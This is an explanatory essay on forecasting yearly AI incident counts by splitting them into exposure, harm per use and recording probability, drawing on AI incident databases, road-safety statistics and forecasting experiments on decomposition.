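# Forecasting AI incidents as exposure times harm rate

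## What does it mean to split an AI incident forecast into use and harm per use?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or, under wider definitions, nearly causes it. For example, a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, a scammer clones a daughter's voice to extort money from her parents, or a lawyer files a brief citing a case that a chatbot made up. Public databases list thousands of these incidents, mostly from news reports, and the yearly totals have risen steeply. Regulators, insurers and AI developers all have reasons to want a forecast of next year's total.

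There are two obvious ways to forecast total AI incidents. Direct extrapolation extends the total's past trend. A split forecast separately projects how much people will use AI and how much harm each unit of use will do, then multiplies the two. Forecasting researchers call this multiplicative decomposition. Analysts of road and air safety commonly split their numbers this way. Whether the extra work is worthwhile for AI is an open question, partly because nobody measures AI use the way governments measure traffic.

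### The terms and the identity

Organisations disagree about what counts as an AI incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a news-based monitor that separates incidents from hazards. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event that has led to actual harm, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, a rights violation or damage to property, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to such harm. The AI Incident Database, an open archive launched in 2020, also counts near harm as an incident. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) gives the example of a bank employee who stops a victim from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer, which counts even though the victim loses nothing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose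 AI* (2025) also includes near misses, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

The forecasting problem is easier to state if we count only harms, so the incident count here is the number of AI-caused harms in a given period, recorded or not. The recorded count is the number of those harms that appear in a particular database.

An incident is a single event, and editors file the news articles about it under one entry. The amount of harm varies between entries. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found twelve matching entries for 2025. Some described one person, but two covered whole platforms and account for nearly all of the estimated harm, which ranges from about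 10,000 to 110,000 conversations.

Three more terms complete the vocabulary:

- **Exposure** is the amount of opportunity for harm: miles driven, conversations held, agent tasks run.
- **Harm rate** is the number of harms per unit of exposure.
- **Recording probability** is the chance that a harm that happened ends up in the database the forecaster is using.

Multiplied together, they give the recorded count:

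**recorded count = exposure × harm rate × recording probability**

This identity is true by definition. The harm rate is harms divided by exposure, and the recording probability is recorded harms divided by harms, so multiplying exposure by both leaves the recorded count. The identity by itself is no evidence that a split forecast will be more accurate, but using it requires a forecaster to commit to a figure for each factor.

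The harm rate depends on the unit chosen to measure exposure. If the number of users stays flat while each user holds twice as many conversations, and harm per conversation stays the same, then harm per user doubles. With a real database, the last factor is also rougher than a true probability, because the entries include near harms and allegations that may turn out to be wrong. Atherton and McGregor write that the editors do not independently adjudicate every factual claim.

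### One count and three readings of it

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes a yearly total of AI incidents in its AI Index, using the AI Incident Database. The index's chapter *Responsible AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The total had stayed under 100 a year until 2022.

Any one of the three factors could have produced the rise alone. People may have used AI 55% more, with each use as dangerous as before. Each use may have become 55% more dangerous. Or AI may have done as much harm in both years while journalists and editors recorded 55% more of it. A mixture is more likely, and harm per use may even have fallen. If use tripled and the recording probability stayed the same, a 55% rise in the count means that harm per use fell by almost half.

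Use did grow fast. The ChatGPT figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected rise from 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to roughly 850 million in December. But the database also includes robotaxi crashes and false facial-recognition matches, and the number of chatbot users doesn't measure exposure to those. So we can't tell from the ChatGPT figures whether the harm rate behind the 362 incidents rose or fell.

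The probability that an incident is recorded also changes. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 entries that the database gained between May and July 2026, at least fifteen of which concern Kosovo. Reports of manipulated media around an election there had prompted Atherton to search the local press and then work backwards through older stories. Most of the Kosovo entries might never have existed without that search, and Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

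Late entries similarly affect the counts for past years. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2024) reported 123 incidents for 2023. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reported 233 for 2024 and called that a 56.4% increase, which implies about 149 for 2023. So 2023 gained about 26 incidents, a fifth of its original total, after the first count was published. Growth in 2024 was therefore 56% against the revised figure and 89% against the original one. The 55% increase for 2025 uses the original 2024 count of 233. If late entries have raised the 2024 count by the same proportion as the 2023 count, the increase falls to about 28%, though 2025 will also gain late entries.

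Incident counts may also rise because there is more news about AI. OECD (2025) observes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This could mean that growing coverage of AI brings more harms to light, or that harm itself is growing, but more slowly than coverage.

Each reading calls for a different response. Mengesha and colleagues suggest controlling deployment or access when exposure drives the harm, and working on the mechanism that causes the damage when the harm rate drives it. If changes in recording explain the rise, there may be no new danger, and a regulator who tightened the rules would be reacting to a change in news coverage. The useful response would be to record incidents more consistently.

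Mengesha and colleagues also sort harms into a grid by whether exposure and harm per use are rising or falling. They call a harm "escalating" when both are rising, and recommend urgent investigation. A harm is "mitigating" when exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, in which case existing safeguards may be working and monitoring should continue. It is "concentrating" when fewer people face the harm but those who do fare worse, which calls for targeted protection. It is "receding" when neither is getting worse. They leave a harm unclassified if the data cannot separate the two trends, as happened with cyberattacks and deepfake scams, two of the harms they tried.

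### How growth in use and a falling harm rate combine

Suppose people triple their use of an AI system while its developers cut the harm per use by 40%. Total harm is then 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 times what it was, a rise of 80%. To keep total harm level, the developers would have to cut the harm per use by two thirds if use tripled, and by 90% if it rose tenfold.

Almost exactly this happened on American roads in the middle of the twentieth century. According to official figures reproduced in *The turning point in the number of traffic fatalities* (Brüde and Elvik, 2015), the United States had 30,775 road deaths over 397,957 million vehicle miles in 1948, or about 7.7 deaths per 100 million miles.

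| United States | 1948 | 1972 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles (millions) | 397,957 | 1,259,786 | × 3.2 |
| Deaths per 100 million miles | 7.7 | 4.4 | × 0.57 |
| Road deaths | 30,775 | 55,600 | × 1.8 |

The table has only two factors because official statistics capture nearly every road death, so the probability that a death is recorded is close to 1 and can be left out. The probability that an AI harm is recorded is not close to 1, so it has to be included as a third factor. In the invented example, where harms rose by 80%, the recorded count would have fallen by 10% if this probability had halved, and risen to 3.6 times its earlier level if it had doubled.

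Brüde and Elvik state that traffic deaths go up as long as traffic grows by a larger percentage than the death rate falls. This shortcut works for small yearly changes. If traffic grows by 6% a year and the death rate falls by 5%, deaths rise by about 0.7% every year. More exactly, if exposure grows by a fraction *g* and the harm rate falls by a fraction *d*, harms change by a factor of (1 + *g*)(1 − *d*). Subtracting one percentage from the other comes close to this when both are a few percent, but it is far off for the larger changes common in AI. In the example of tripled use, 200% minus 40% is 160%, twice the true increase of 80%.

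### Safer per use, less harm in total, and a predictable count

Deaths per mile driven in the United States were 43% lower in 1972 than in 1948, but total road deaths were higher by 24,825. People arguing about whether AI is "getting safer" often confuse harm per use with total harm, and then add a question about prediction that can't be answered with either measure.

The harm rate alone measures whether each use is becoming safer. It matters most to somebody deciding whether to use a system, or to a developer comparing this year's model with last year's. The AI Incident Database's website gives an example from air travel, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The yearly number of deaths has fallen by less, because people fly much more now.

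Whether total harm is growing depends on both exposure and harm rate. Total harm is what matters to hospitals, courts and insurers, who have to deal with every case, however small a share of use it represents. It can easily grow while the harm rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that American conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025, while those with harmful responses rose about 1.7 times, so a smaller share of conversations was harmful but there were more of them. They class this as "mitigating", and caution that the label can apply even when total harm is large and growing.

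An incident count alone is not enough to determine either use or harm per use. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure and a clear account of the bias in coverage.

Another question is how accurately anyone can predict next year's count. In practice this means the recorded count, since nobody can check a forecast against unrecorded harms. A count may be quite easy to predict even when its causes are obscure, if whatever drives it continues at the same pace. Conversely, a forecaster could know for certain that chatbots had become safer per conversation and still miss next year's total by a wide margin, because the editors had started searching another country's newspapers and recorded more incidents.

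Direct extrapolation needs only the past incident counts. If 2026 repeats the 55% rise, the count goes from 362 to about 560. A split forecast needs a growth figure for each factor. For example, if use doubles, harm per use falls by 30% and the recording probability holds steady (these numbers are made up), the count grows by a factor of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, to about 507. This takes more guesses, and each can be wrong. But each is a claim about something in the world, so a critic with better data on AI use can correct that part and keep the rest.

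The assumption that recording stays steady is a guess like the others, and a doubtful one given how much the 2023 figure changed. A forecaster can avoid this assumption by forecasting harms instead of recorded incidents, but no published total of harms exists to check that forecast against.

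## When does the split forecast differ from a straight extrapolation?

Projecting exposure and harm rate separately takes more work than extrapolating the incident count, and may give exactly the same number. The two forecasts must agree if both assume steady growth and fit it to the same years. The split forecast can be more accurate only if it drops the steady-growth assumption or uses different years.

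### Two straight trends add up to a third

Suppose for now that the database records every harm, so that the count is exposure times harm rate. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

**log count = log exposure + log harm rate**

On a log scale, a quantity that grows by the same percentage every year is a straight line, and a steeper line means faster growth. Forecasters usually fit such a line by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances from the data. Its slope is

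**slope = Σ (t − t̄) · y(t) ÷ Σ (t − t̄)²**

where *y(t)* is the log of the quantity in year *t* and *t̄* is the average year. Each year's figure gets a weight that depends only on the dates, so the slope is a weighted sum of the data. Since every log count is the sum of a log exposure and a log harm rate, the slope for the count is the sum of the other two slopes. The same holds for the height of the line. Multiplying the two projections therefore gives the direct forecast exactly, in every future year.

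Three years of invented data show this:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Fitted yearly growth | Forecast for year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (millions) | 100 | 200 | 600 | × 2.449 | 1,374 |
| Harms per million | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | × 0.707 | 0.3684 |
| Harms | 100 | 160 | 300 | × 1.732 | 506 |

The first two forecasts multiply to 506, the same number we get by extrapolating the trend in harms directly. Adding a third factor for the recording probability would make no difference, because the sum of three straight lines is also a straight line.

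The split forecast also matches the straight extrapolation under any method that applies one fixed set of weights to the logarithms of past figures, such as repeating last year's growth. The two match only roughly under Poisson regression, a standard tool for small counts, because it gives more weight to years with more expected incidents. They differ when straight lines are fitted to the raw figures, because the product of two such lines is a curve.

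Economists face a similar choice with inflation, which they can forecast as a whole or build up from the prices of food, energy and services. Hendry and Hubrich (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, worked out the theory for a total with two components. Their algebra applies directly to log exposure and log harm rate when both components have a weight of one. They found that forecasting the total directly from the past values of both the total and its components is no less accurate than forecasting the components and adding them up. The benefit comes from using the component data, with or without splitting the forecast.

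Separate data on use and harm per use can help even without outside news, because they show which factor drove last year's rise. Steady growth in use will probably continue, but a one-off jump in harm per use may not. According to Lütkepohl (2010), *Forecasting Nonlinear Aggregates and Aggregates with Time-varying Weights*, component data improve the forecast of a product or a sum unless their past values add no predictive information beyond the total's own past. A forecaster who fits the same kind of trend to both factors loses this advantage.

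Component data can make a forecast less accurate in practice, though not in theory, because the forecaster has to estimate more parameters from the same few observations. Lütkepohl notes that the extra estimation error can outweigh the benefit of the added data. Hendry and Hubrich tested this on monthly euro-area inflation from 1992 to 2001, with five price components. One month ahead, a model that included selected components was slightly more accurate than one using only inflation's own past. Twelve months ahead, a simple model of inflation's own past was the most accurate. AI incident counts amount to a handful of yearly totals, so extra parameters probably reduce accuracy even more there.

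### Where a difference can come from

Sometimes the two forecasts differ only because the data cover different years. Suppose a forecaster has ten years of incident counts, which grew by an average of 20% a year, but usage figures for only the last three years, when incidents grew by 50% a year. Direct extrapolation from all ten years gives 20% growth, while the split forecast gives 50%. Direct extrapolation from the last three years also gives 50%, so the difference comes from the choice of years rather than the split. A fair test of the two methods has to use the same years for both.

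The split forecast also differs from a straight extrapolation when the two factors follow curves of different shapes. Koornstra (1992), in *The Evolution of Mobility and Road Safety*, wrote road deaths as vehicle kilometres times deaths per kilometre and modelled each with a different curve. Traffic followed an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off towards a ceiling. The death rate fell steadily towards zero. On a log scale, the death rate is a straight line but traffic bends, so their sum, log deaths, also bends and no straight trend can match it.

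A forecaster could fit a bending curve to the incident count itself, but it would be hard to know where to bend it. We can reason about the limits on AI use, such as the number of people and the hours in a day, but nobody has a comparable argument for a ceiling on incidents. The best reason to split the forecast is that much of what people know about the future of AI concerns either use or safety, and is hard to apply to a count that mixes them.

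### A worked example over four years

The example starts with a count of 100 incidents. Exposure triples in the first year, then grows by factors of 2, 1.5 and 1.25 over the next three years as use approaches its limit. The harm rate falls by 40% a year. The next-to-last column shows the count if the harm rate stops falling after year one, and the last column shows the count if it keeps growing at its first-year rate.

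| Year | Growth in exposure | Harms, rate falls 40% every year | Harms, rate falls in year 1 only | Direct extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | × 3 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 2 | × 2 | 216 | 360 | 324 |
| 3 | × 1.5 | 194 | 540 | 583 |
| 4 | × 1.25 | 146 | 675 | 1,050 |

At the end of year one, every forecaster has seen the same 80% rise in incidents. If the harm rate keeps falling, direct extrapolation is too high by a factor of 7.2 by year four. The whole gap comes from exposure, which grew 11.25-fold but would have grown 81-fold at its original pace.

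In the rerun, a forecaster who got exposure exactly right but wrongly expected the harm rate to keep falling would predict 146 harms in year four, when the actual number would be 675. Direct extrapolation would be closer, at 1,050. In year three it would be only 8% too high, because it overestimates both the growth in use and the fall in the harm rate, and the two errors partly cancel.

The comparison is a little unfair, since a forecaster could update every year instead of extending the first year's growth. Repeating the latest year's growth would give forecasts that are 50% too high for year two, 33% for year three and 20% for year four. So the split matters most for forecasts made several years ahead, while growth is changing quickly.

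Hendry and Mizon (2011), in *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy*, studied models that use a separately forecast driver, as a split forecast uses exposure. When the driver's average shifts, forecasting it reduces the bias only if the forecast is closer to the new average than the old average was. This is easy to achieve if yearly growth in exposure is about to drop from 3 times to 1.25 times. A projected doubling would be 60% too high, but repeating the old growth would be 140% too high. If growth is about to drop from 1.3 times to 1.25 times, the projection has to land between about 1.2 and 1.3 times to reduce the bias, and a forecaster might do better to keep the old figure.

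Hendry and Mizon also found that when the driver's average has not shifted, forecasting it accurately does nothing to prevent forecast failure. If AI use keeps growing as before while a new kind of product makes each use more dangerous, even a perfect exposure forecast won't keep the incident forecast from failing. Past data on the components also don't protect against a change that arrives just as the forecast is made. Hendry and Hubrich (2011), in *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*, found that such shifts affect the accuracy of every method they compared, but not how the methods rank.

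### When a rising count turns

The count in the example peaks in year two. In general, a rising count turns once the yearly factor (1 + *g*)(1 − *d*), with *g* the growth in exposure and *d* the fall in the harm rate, drops below 1. That happens when

**growth in exposure drops below d ÷ (1 − d)**

When the harm rate falls by 40% a year, the incident count falls only if exposure grows by less than 67% (0.4 ÷ 0.6). Exposure grows by 100% in year two and 50% in year three, so the count starts to fall in year three. The shortcut that Brüde and Elvik use compares exposure growth directly with the 40% fall. Because 50% is more than 40%, it would put the peak a year too late.

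Harm can peak while exposure is still rising. Kopits and Cropper (2005), in *Traffic fatalities and economic growth*, found that road deaths per person start to decline once a country's income reaches about $8,600 per person, in 1985 international prices. Vehicles per person keep rising with income, though more and more slowly, so the decline comes from falling deaths per vehicle.

Total harm can rise and then fall only if growth in exposure slows or the fall in the harm rate speeds up. If both change by a constant percentage each year, each follows a straight line on a log scale. Their product does too, so total harm either rises for ever or never rises at all. Brüde and Elvik criticise earlier researchers on this point. Siem Oppe, for example, had written that the fall in road deaths after 1970 "does not need a special explanation", since traffic was always rising and the death rate always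 falling.

Koornstra's S-curve does guarantee a peak if exposure initially grows fast enough to outpace the falling harm rate. On the simplest S-curve, the logistic, percentage growth shrinks in proportion to how much of the ceiling exposure has already used up. Total harm then peaks when exposure reaches this share of its ceiling:

**1 − (rate of decline in harm per use ÷ early growth rate of exposure)**

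Both rates are continuously compounded. If use triples yearly at first (a rate of 1.10) and the harm rate falls by 40% a year (0.51), incidents peak when exposure is just over half its ceiling. The formula's accuracy depends on the forecaster's estimate of the ceiling. Early growth in an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from growth at a constant percentage, so early usage data help very little in predicting when the peak will come.

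### Errors that multiply and errors that cancel

Both projections will be off somewhat, and their errors multiply. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, point out that if both are 20% too high, the result is 44% too high, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the result is only 4% too low.

The general formula uses the variance, a measure of how widely errors spread, and the covariance, which is positive when two errors tend to go in the same direction. For errors in the log forecasts:

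**variance (count) = variance (exposure) + variance (harm rate) + 2 × covariance**

Suppose each factor has a typical error of about 35% (a standard deviation of 0.3 in logs). If the errors are unrelated, the typical error in the count is about 53%. With a correlation of +0.5 it is 68%, and with a correlation of −0.5 it is 35%. So if a direct forecast of the count would typically miss by 40%, the split is worth making only if the errors offset each other or the forecaster can project the factors more accurately. MacGregor and Armstrong likewise recommend splitting when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and their errors don't have a strong positive correlation. Experimental results are mixed but fit this advice. Armstrong (2005), in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, reports that splitting more than halved the error where the conditions for it held at least partly, and had little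 effect elsewhere.

It is hard to say whether the covariance is positive or negative for AI. A surge of inexperienced users could push both use and harm per use above forecast. But developers may find and fix faults sooner in widely used systems. Koornstra saw signs of an offsetting pattern on the roads, where the decline in the death rate tended to stall after traffic had grown unusually slowly. By contrast, Hendry and Hubrich attribute the poor results of adding up component forecasts of inflation partly to shocks that moved several prices in the same direction.

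Some errors in measuring exposure don't affect the forecast. Suppose 100 harms occur in 50 million conversations, but the forecaster's source counts only half of the conversations. The measured harm rate is then 4 per million instead of 2. If use triples and the true harm rate stays the same, the forecaster multiplies 75 million by 4 per million and gets 300 harms, which is correct. The error cancels because the forecaster calculated the harm rate from the same undercount. It would not cancel if the forecaster took the harm rate from another source, such as a laboratory test of how often a model gives dangerous answers.

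Nothing in the calculation cancels an error in projected growth. If there were 100 harms this year and the harm rate stays constant, a forecaster who expects use to double will predict 200 harms, but there will be 300 if use triples. These errors compound over several years. Overestimating the growth factor by 20% in each of four years roughly doubles the forecast.

An intermediate case occurs when the measurement error changes over time. Suppose the source captures a larger share of conversations every year. Measured exposure then grows too fast, and the measured harm rate falls too fast. If a forecaster extends both trends, the two errors still cancel. But if the forecaster replaces the exposure trend with a more accurate outside projection and keeps the old harm rate trend, the forecast will have too few harms.

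### A recording probability that drifts

Dividing the count in a real incident database by exposure gives the harm rate times the probability that an incident is recorded, so any trend in that probability changes the estimated harm rate. If true harm per use falls by 10% a year while the recording probability rises by 20%, the estimate rises by 8% a year, since 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. A forecaster would wrongly conclude that AI is becoming more dangerous per use.

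Drift in the recording probability can also shift the year in which incidents appear to peak. In the four-year example, the harm rate falls by 40% a year. If the recording probability also rises by a quarter each year, from 20% to 49%, a recorded count that starts at 100 goes to 225, 338, 380 and then 356. It peaks in year three, although harm peaked in year two.

The blended trend forecasts the recorded count well as long as recording keeps improving at the same pace. That can't last, because the probability that a harm is recorded can't exceed 1, and a database can also lose editors or funding. Splitting the count by exposure gives no warning of this, because the recorded count and exposure determine only the product of the harm rate and the probability of recording. Separating those two factors takes independent evidence on recording, such as a second database that covers the same harms.

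### Forecasting all three and making them agree

A forecaster can combine the two approaches by forecasting the count, exposure and harm rate separately, then adjusting all three so that the count equals exposure times harm rate. Statisticians call this reconciliation. The method in *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues, 2025) looks for the closest figures to the original forecasts that satisfy this equation, and can adjust the less reliable forecasts more.

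In the four-year example, direct extrapolation gives 1,050 incidents for year four and the split gives 146. If the forecaster trusts the log forecasts of incidents, exposure and harm rate equally, and their errors are unrelated, reconciling them changes each by the same factor and gives about 544 incidents. If the forecaster trusts the direct extrapolation less, the reconciled count is closer to 146.

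Girolimetto and colleagues tested reconciliation on deaths, population and death rates among American men from 1969 to 2019. They forecast the death rate with one kind of model, and deaths and population with another. At the one-year horizon, dividing forecast deaths by forecast population gave about half the error of forecasting the rate directly. This advantage disappeared at the ten-year horizon. The best reconciled forecasts did better than both methods at each horizon, with errors 52% below those of the direct forecast at one year and 8% below at ten. AI forecasters lack the nearly complete death counts and good population estimates that this study had.

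Biswas, Zambon and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation*, extend the idea from single figures to full probability distributions. Their faster method assumes that errors in the derived quantity are independent of errors in the others, which is doubtful when the forecaster computed the harm rate from the other two series. They also warn that the method's bell-shaped distributions fit low counts poorly. That would be a problem for a category like chatbot-related self-harm, which had twelve database entries in 2025.

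## What have forecasting experiments found about splitting a problem into factors?

MacGregor and Armstrong tested whether splitting a problem into factors makes people's estimates more accurate by having them guess numbers from almanacs, with and without splitting. Armstrong later ran a test closer to incident forecasting, using yearly series that included car and airline accidents. Splitting made estimates far more accurate for some problems, made little difference for others, and made estimates much less accurate for a few.

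### Guessing numbers from an almanac

MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and had them estimate ten quantities, from the number of US presidents to the world's wheat harvest. They assigned people at random either to guess a quantity directly or to guess a few components that multiply to give it. The participants made 1,078 estimates in all.

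The score was an error ratio, meaning the estimate divided by the truth or the truth divided by the estimate, whichever is larger. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer ten times too high or too low scores 10. In the table, "spread" measures how much the participants disagreed. It is the upper-quartile guess divided by the lower-quartile guess.

| Quantity | True answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, split | Spread, direct | Spread, split |
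|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inches around a 50-cent coin | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US, yearly | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 | 10 | 138 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 | 42 | 55 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 | 200 | 2.3 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 | 23 | 71 |
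| Pairs of athletic shoes made, yearly | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 | 100 | 12 |
| Car accidents, yearly | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 | 15 | 52 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made, yearly | 124 million | 17 | 10 | 100 | 29 |
| Bushels of wheat grown, yearly | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 | 2,000 | 7.8 |

MacGregor and Armstrong had predicted that splitting would help only with quantities that are unfamiliar and very large (seven or more digits), because people have little feeling for numbers in the millions. Splitting helped with five of the six very large quantities and hurt with three of the four small ones, though several of these differences were not statistically significant.

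Splitting the problem shrank the error ratio for a typical large quantity by a factor of three or four. The paper describes this benefit as a roughly 20-fold improvement, but that figure is a median difference of 19.78, found by subtracting the error ratio of each split estimate from that of the direct estimate.

Splitting the problem improved estimates of car accidents the most. Half of the people who guessed directly put the yearly number between 100,000 and about 1.5 million, when the true number was 24.1 million. Splitting cut the average error ratio from 93 to 1.9. The 1.9 looks slightly too low, because the quartiles of the split estimates (1.2 million and 63 million) imply an average of at least 2.7, but that would still be far below 93.

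For the number of Argentine immigrants, splitting the problem raised the error ratio from 4.9 to 47. The middle half of the direct guesses lay between 2,000 and 20,000, a range that includes the true figure of 2,800. The middle half of the split estimates lay between about 4,000 and 550,000. MacGregor and Armstrong explain that participants were as unsure of each component as of the total, so the split replaced one hard question with several that were just as hard. Their errors in the components were also related, so they were less likely to cancel. One component was the population of the United States, which a real forecaster would have looked up but the typical participant got wrong by a factor of two.

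Splitting reduced very large errors but did not make close answers more common. Of the split estimates, 9.0% came within 10% of the truth, compared with 10.9% of the direct ones. Splitting can improve an incident forecast much less, because someone who knows last year's incident count is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 93.

MacGregor and Armstrong end with a procedure for deciding when to split a problem. One step is to have people estimate the quantity both directly and by factors, and to keep the direct approach if its estimates vary less. On their ten problems, this test gives the more accurate method nine times. The exception is car accidents, where the direct estimates varied less but were nearly all far too low.

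Two earlier experiments, from 1975 and 1988, show a similar pattern. MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed the 1988 experiment and found that splitting cut the median error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0 for six huge and uncertain quantities, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 for five that were more familiar, such as the number of physicians. Armstrong had worked on the 1975 experiment and MacGregor on the 1988 one, but they also cite an experiment by other researchers, Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993), in which splitting beat direct estimates for three quantities of at least eight digits.

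### Car accidents, airline accidents and causal forces

An incident forecaster usually has past counts to extend, so tests on time series are more relevant than tests where people guess almanac facts. The most relevant is the 2005 test that Armstrong ran with Fred Collopy and Thomas Yokum.

The test relies on causal forces. *Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1993) defines a causal force as the combined directional effect of everything that influences a series' trend. A growth force pushes a series up regardless of its recent trend, as active marketing does for sales. A decay force pushes it down, as rising efficiency does for production costs. Other forces reinforce the current trend, resist it, or pull the series back towards an average. Forces can change over time. Early in an epidemic, each new carrier spreads the disease further, but later immunisation works against any rise.

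Armstrong and Collopy tested whether knowing the force improves a forecast. They classified the forces on 104 annual economic and demographic series themselves. They called a force clear only if they agreed on it, neither felt uncertain, and one of them gave the same answer again about three months later. For the 79 series with clear forces, using the force cut the median error of six-year forecasts by 14% and that of one-year forecasts by about 1%. For the other 25, it made six-year forecasts slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

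*Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) uses road deaths as its example of when to split a problem. Causal forces push miles driven up and deaths per mile down, so an expert can't say which way total deaths should go. Forecasting the two factors separately lets the forecaster use knowledge about what causes each to change.

Armstrong and the other researchers expected splitting to help when four conditions hold:

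- The total is highly uncertain.
- The forecaster knows enough about the subject to identify different forces on the components.
- Those forces push in opposite directions.
- The forecaster can predict each component more accurately than the total.

They tried this on 12 annual series about car accidents, airline accidents, personal computer sales, airline revenues and cigarette production. The series ranged from 16 to 56 years, and the longest was on highway safety. They forecast up to ten years ahead, then moved the starting point forward and forecast again, which gave about 800 forecasts.

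They checked the fourth condition numerically. A series met it if forecasts of each component had smaller errors than forecasts of the total during an early trial period, or if each component varied less around its trend than the total did. Nine of the 12 series met the conditions at least partly, and splitting reduced their typical forecast error by more than half. The reduction was about two thirds in the five series that clearly met the conditions and about half in the four that partly met them. Splitting had little effect in the other three. Armstrong and colleagues later put the reduction for the nine series at 64% and said the 56% in the original paper was a typographical error.

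This is encouraging for splitting accident forecasts into factors. The numerical checks use only early data, so a forecaster could run them before choosing a method. Splitting a series that failed the checks did little harm to accuracy, unlike splitting the question about Argentine immigrants.

Twelve series on five subjects is a small sample. The 800 forecasts are far from independent, since forecasts from neighbouring starting years share most of their data and often cover the same future years. The 64% figure covers computers and cigarettes as well as accidents, so it is not an estimate for accidents alone. The researchers also chose the components and judged which forces acted on them, and other people might have chosen differently. The gain must also depend on the method of extrapolation, because a forecaster who fitted a constant growth rate to every series over the same years would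 have got identical forecasts with and without the split.

### What the 35% average includes

Armstrong and colleagues also reviewed the wider research on splitting. Tessier and Armstrong (2015), in *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change*, report that splitting improved accuracy in all 16 earlier studies and reduced errors by an average of 35% in the eight that measured the improvement. The published review has 17 studies and nine measurements, apparently because it adds Tessier and Armstrong's own study.

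The 35% is weak evidence for multiplying exposure by harm rate, because seven of the nine measurements come from additive splits, in which the forecaster adds up parts such as regions or products. For example, Tessier and Armstrong estimated the current level of hotel sales separately from the future change.

Only two of the nine involve multiplication. One is a 23% reduction in error from adjusting monthly economic data for the time of year. The other comes from three sets of guessing experiments that MacGregor reviewed, where error fell by 36%, 50% and 67%. The average excludes the accident test because Armstrong and colleagues list it under a separate guideline.

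They also average all the comparisons within a study before averaging across studies, so a study's positive average can hide a failure as bad as the one with Argentine immigrants. "Improved accuracy in all 16 studies" therefore does not mean that splitting improved every forecast.

The same few people produced much of this research. Armstrong co-wrote the review, the accident test and the 1994 experiment, and four of the nine measurements come from studies by Armstrong or MacGregor. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists only five works that cite Armstrong's accident test, two of them by Armstrong. The index misses many publications, but it gives no sign that many researchers have tried to replicate the test.

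Armstrong and colleagues report that Carson, Cenesizoglu and Parker (2011) forecast American air passengers separately for the 179 busiest airports and added up the results, with about half the error of forecasting the national total directly. Passenger numbers are a measure of exposure, so this suggests that forecasts of AI use might improve if forecasters projected chatbots, coding agents and robotaxis separately. The results of additive splits vary, though. In Hendry and Hubrich's work on inflation, adding up forecasts of the components did poorly.

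In a more recent independent test on deaths among American men, Girolimetto and colleagues found that the advantage of forecasting deaths and population separately disappeared by ten years ahead. Armstrong and Collopy found the opposite pattern, with causal knowledge helping more at longer horizons. The results don't strictly conflict, because Girolimetto and colleagues forecast the rate instead of the total and used different kinds of models for different series. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a split always becomes more valuable further ahead.

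### Do AI incidents meet the conditions?

The pressure on AI use is clearly upward, but the pressure on the harm rate is harder to identify, because developers fix known faults while new products create new ways to do damage. Mengesha and colleagues identified a falling harm rate for chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm, but could not identify a trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

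A harm rate calculated from a database also includes the recording probability, which can rise or fall over time. If experts can't agree on the net direction, Armstrong and Collopy's results suggest leaving the causal judgement out. If harm per use is rising along with exposure, the total has a clear growth force, and splitting it adds little knowledge about its direction. So this condition is easier to meet for a narrow category with good safety data than for a whole database's total.

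The recorded incident count for the coming year is a modest number that can be forecast fairly well without splitting it into factors. A forecaster who expected the 56.4% growth that Stanford HAI reported for 2024 to continue would have predicted 364 incidents for 2025, only two more than the first published count. That was partly luck, because growth measured from the original 2023 count would have led to a forecast of 441. But even 441 has an error ratio of only 1.2, so splitting the problem into factors could not have reduced the error as much as it did in the almanac experiment.

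The total amount of harm, recorded or not, is far less certain. The top of Mengesha and colleagues' range for chatbot-related self-harm in 2025 is about eleven times the bottom. Forecasters have no series of past totals to extend, so they have little choice but to multiply estimated use by estimated harm per use. Forecasts of the recorded count several years ahead fall in between, since a past series exists but nobody knows how long its growth will last.

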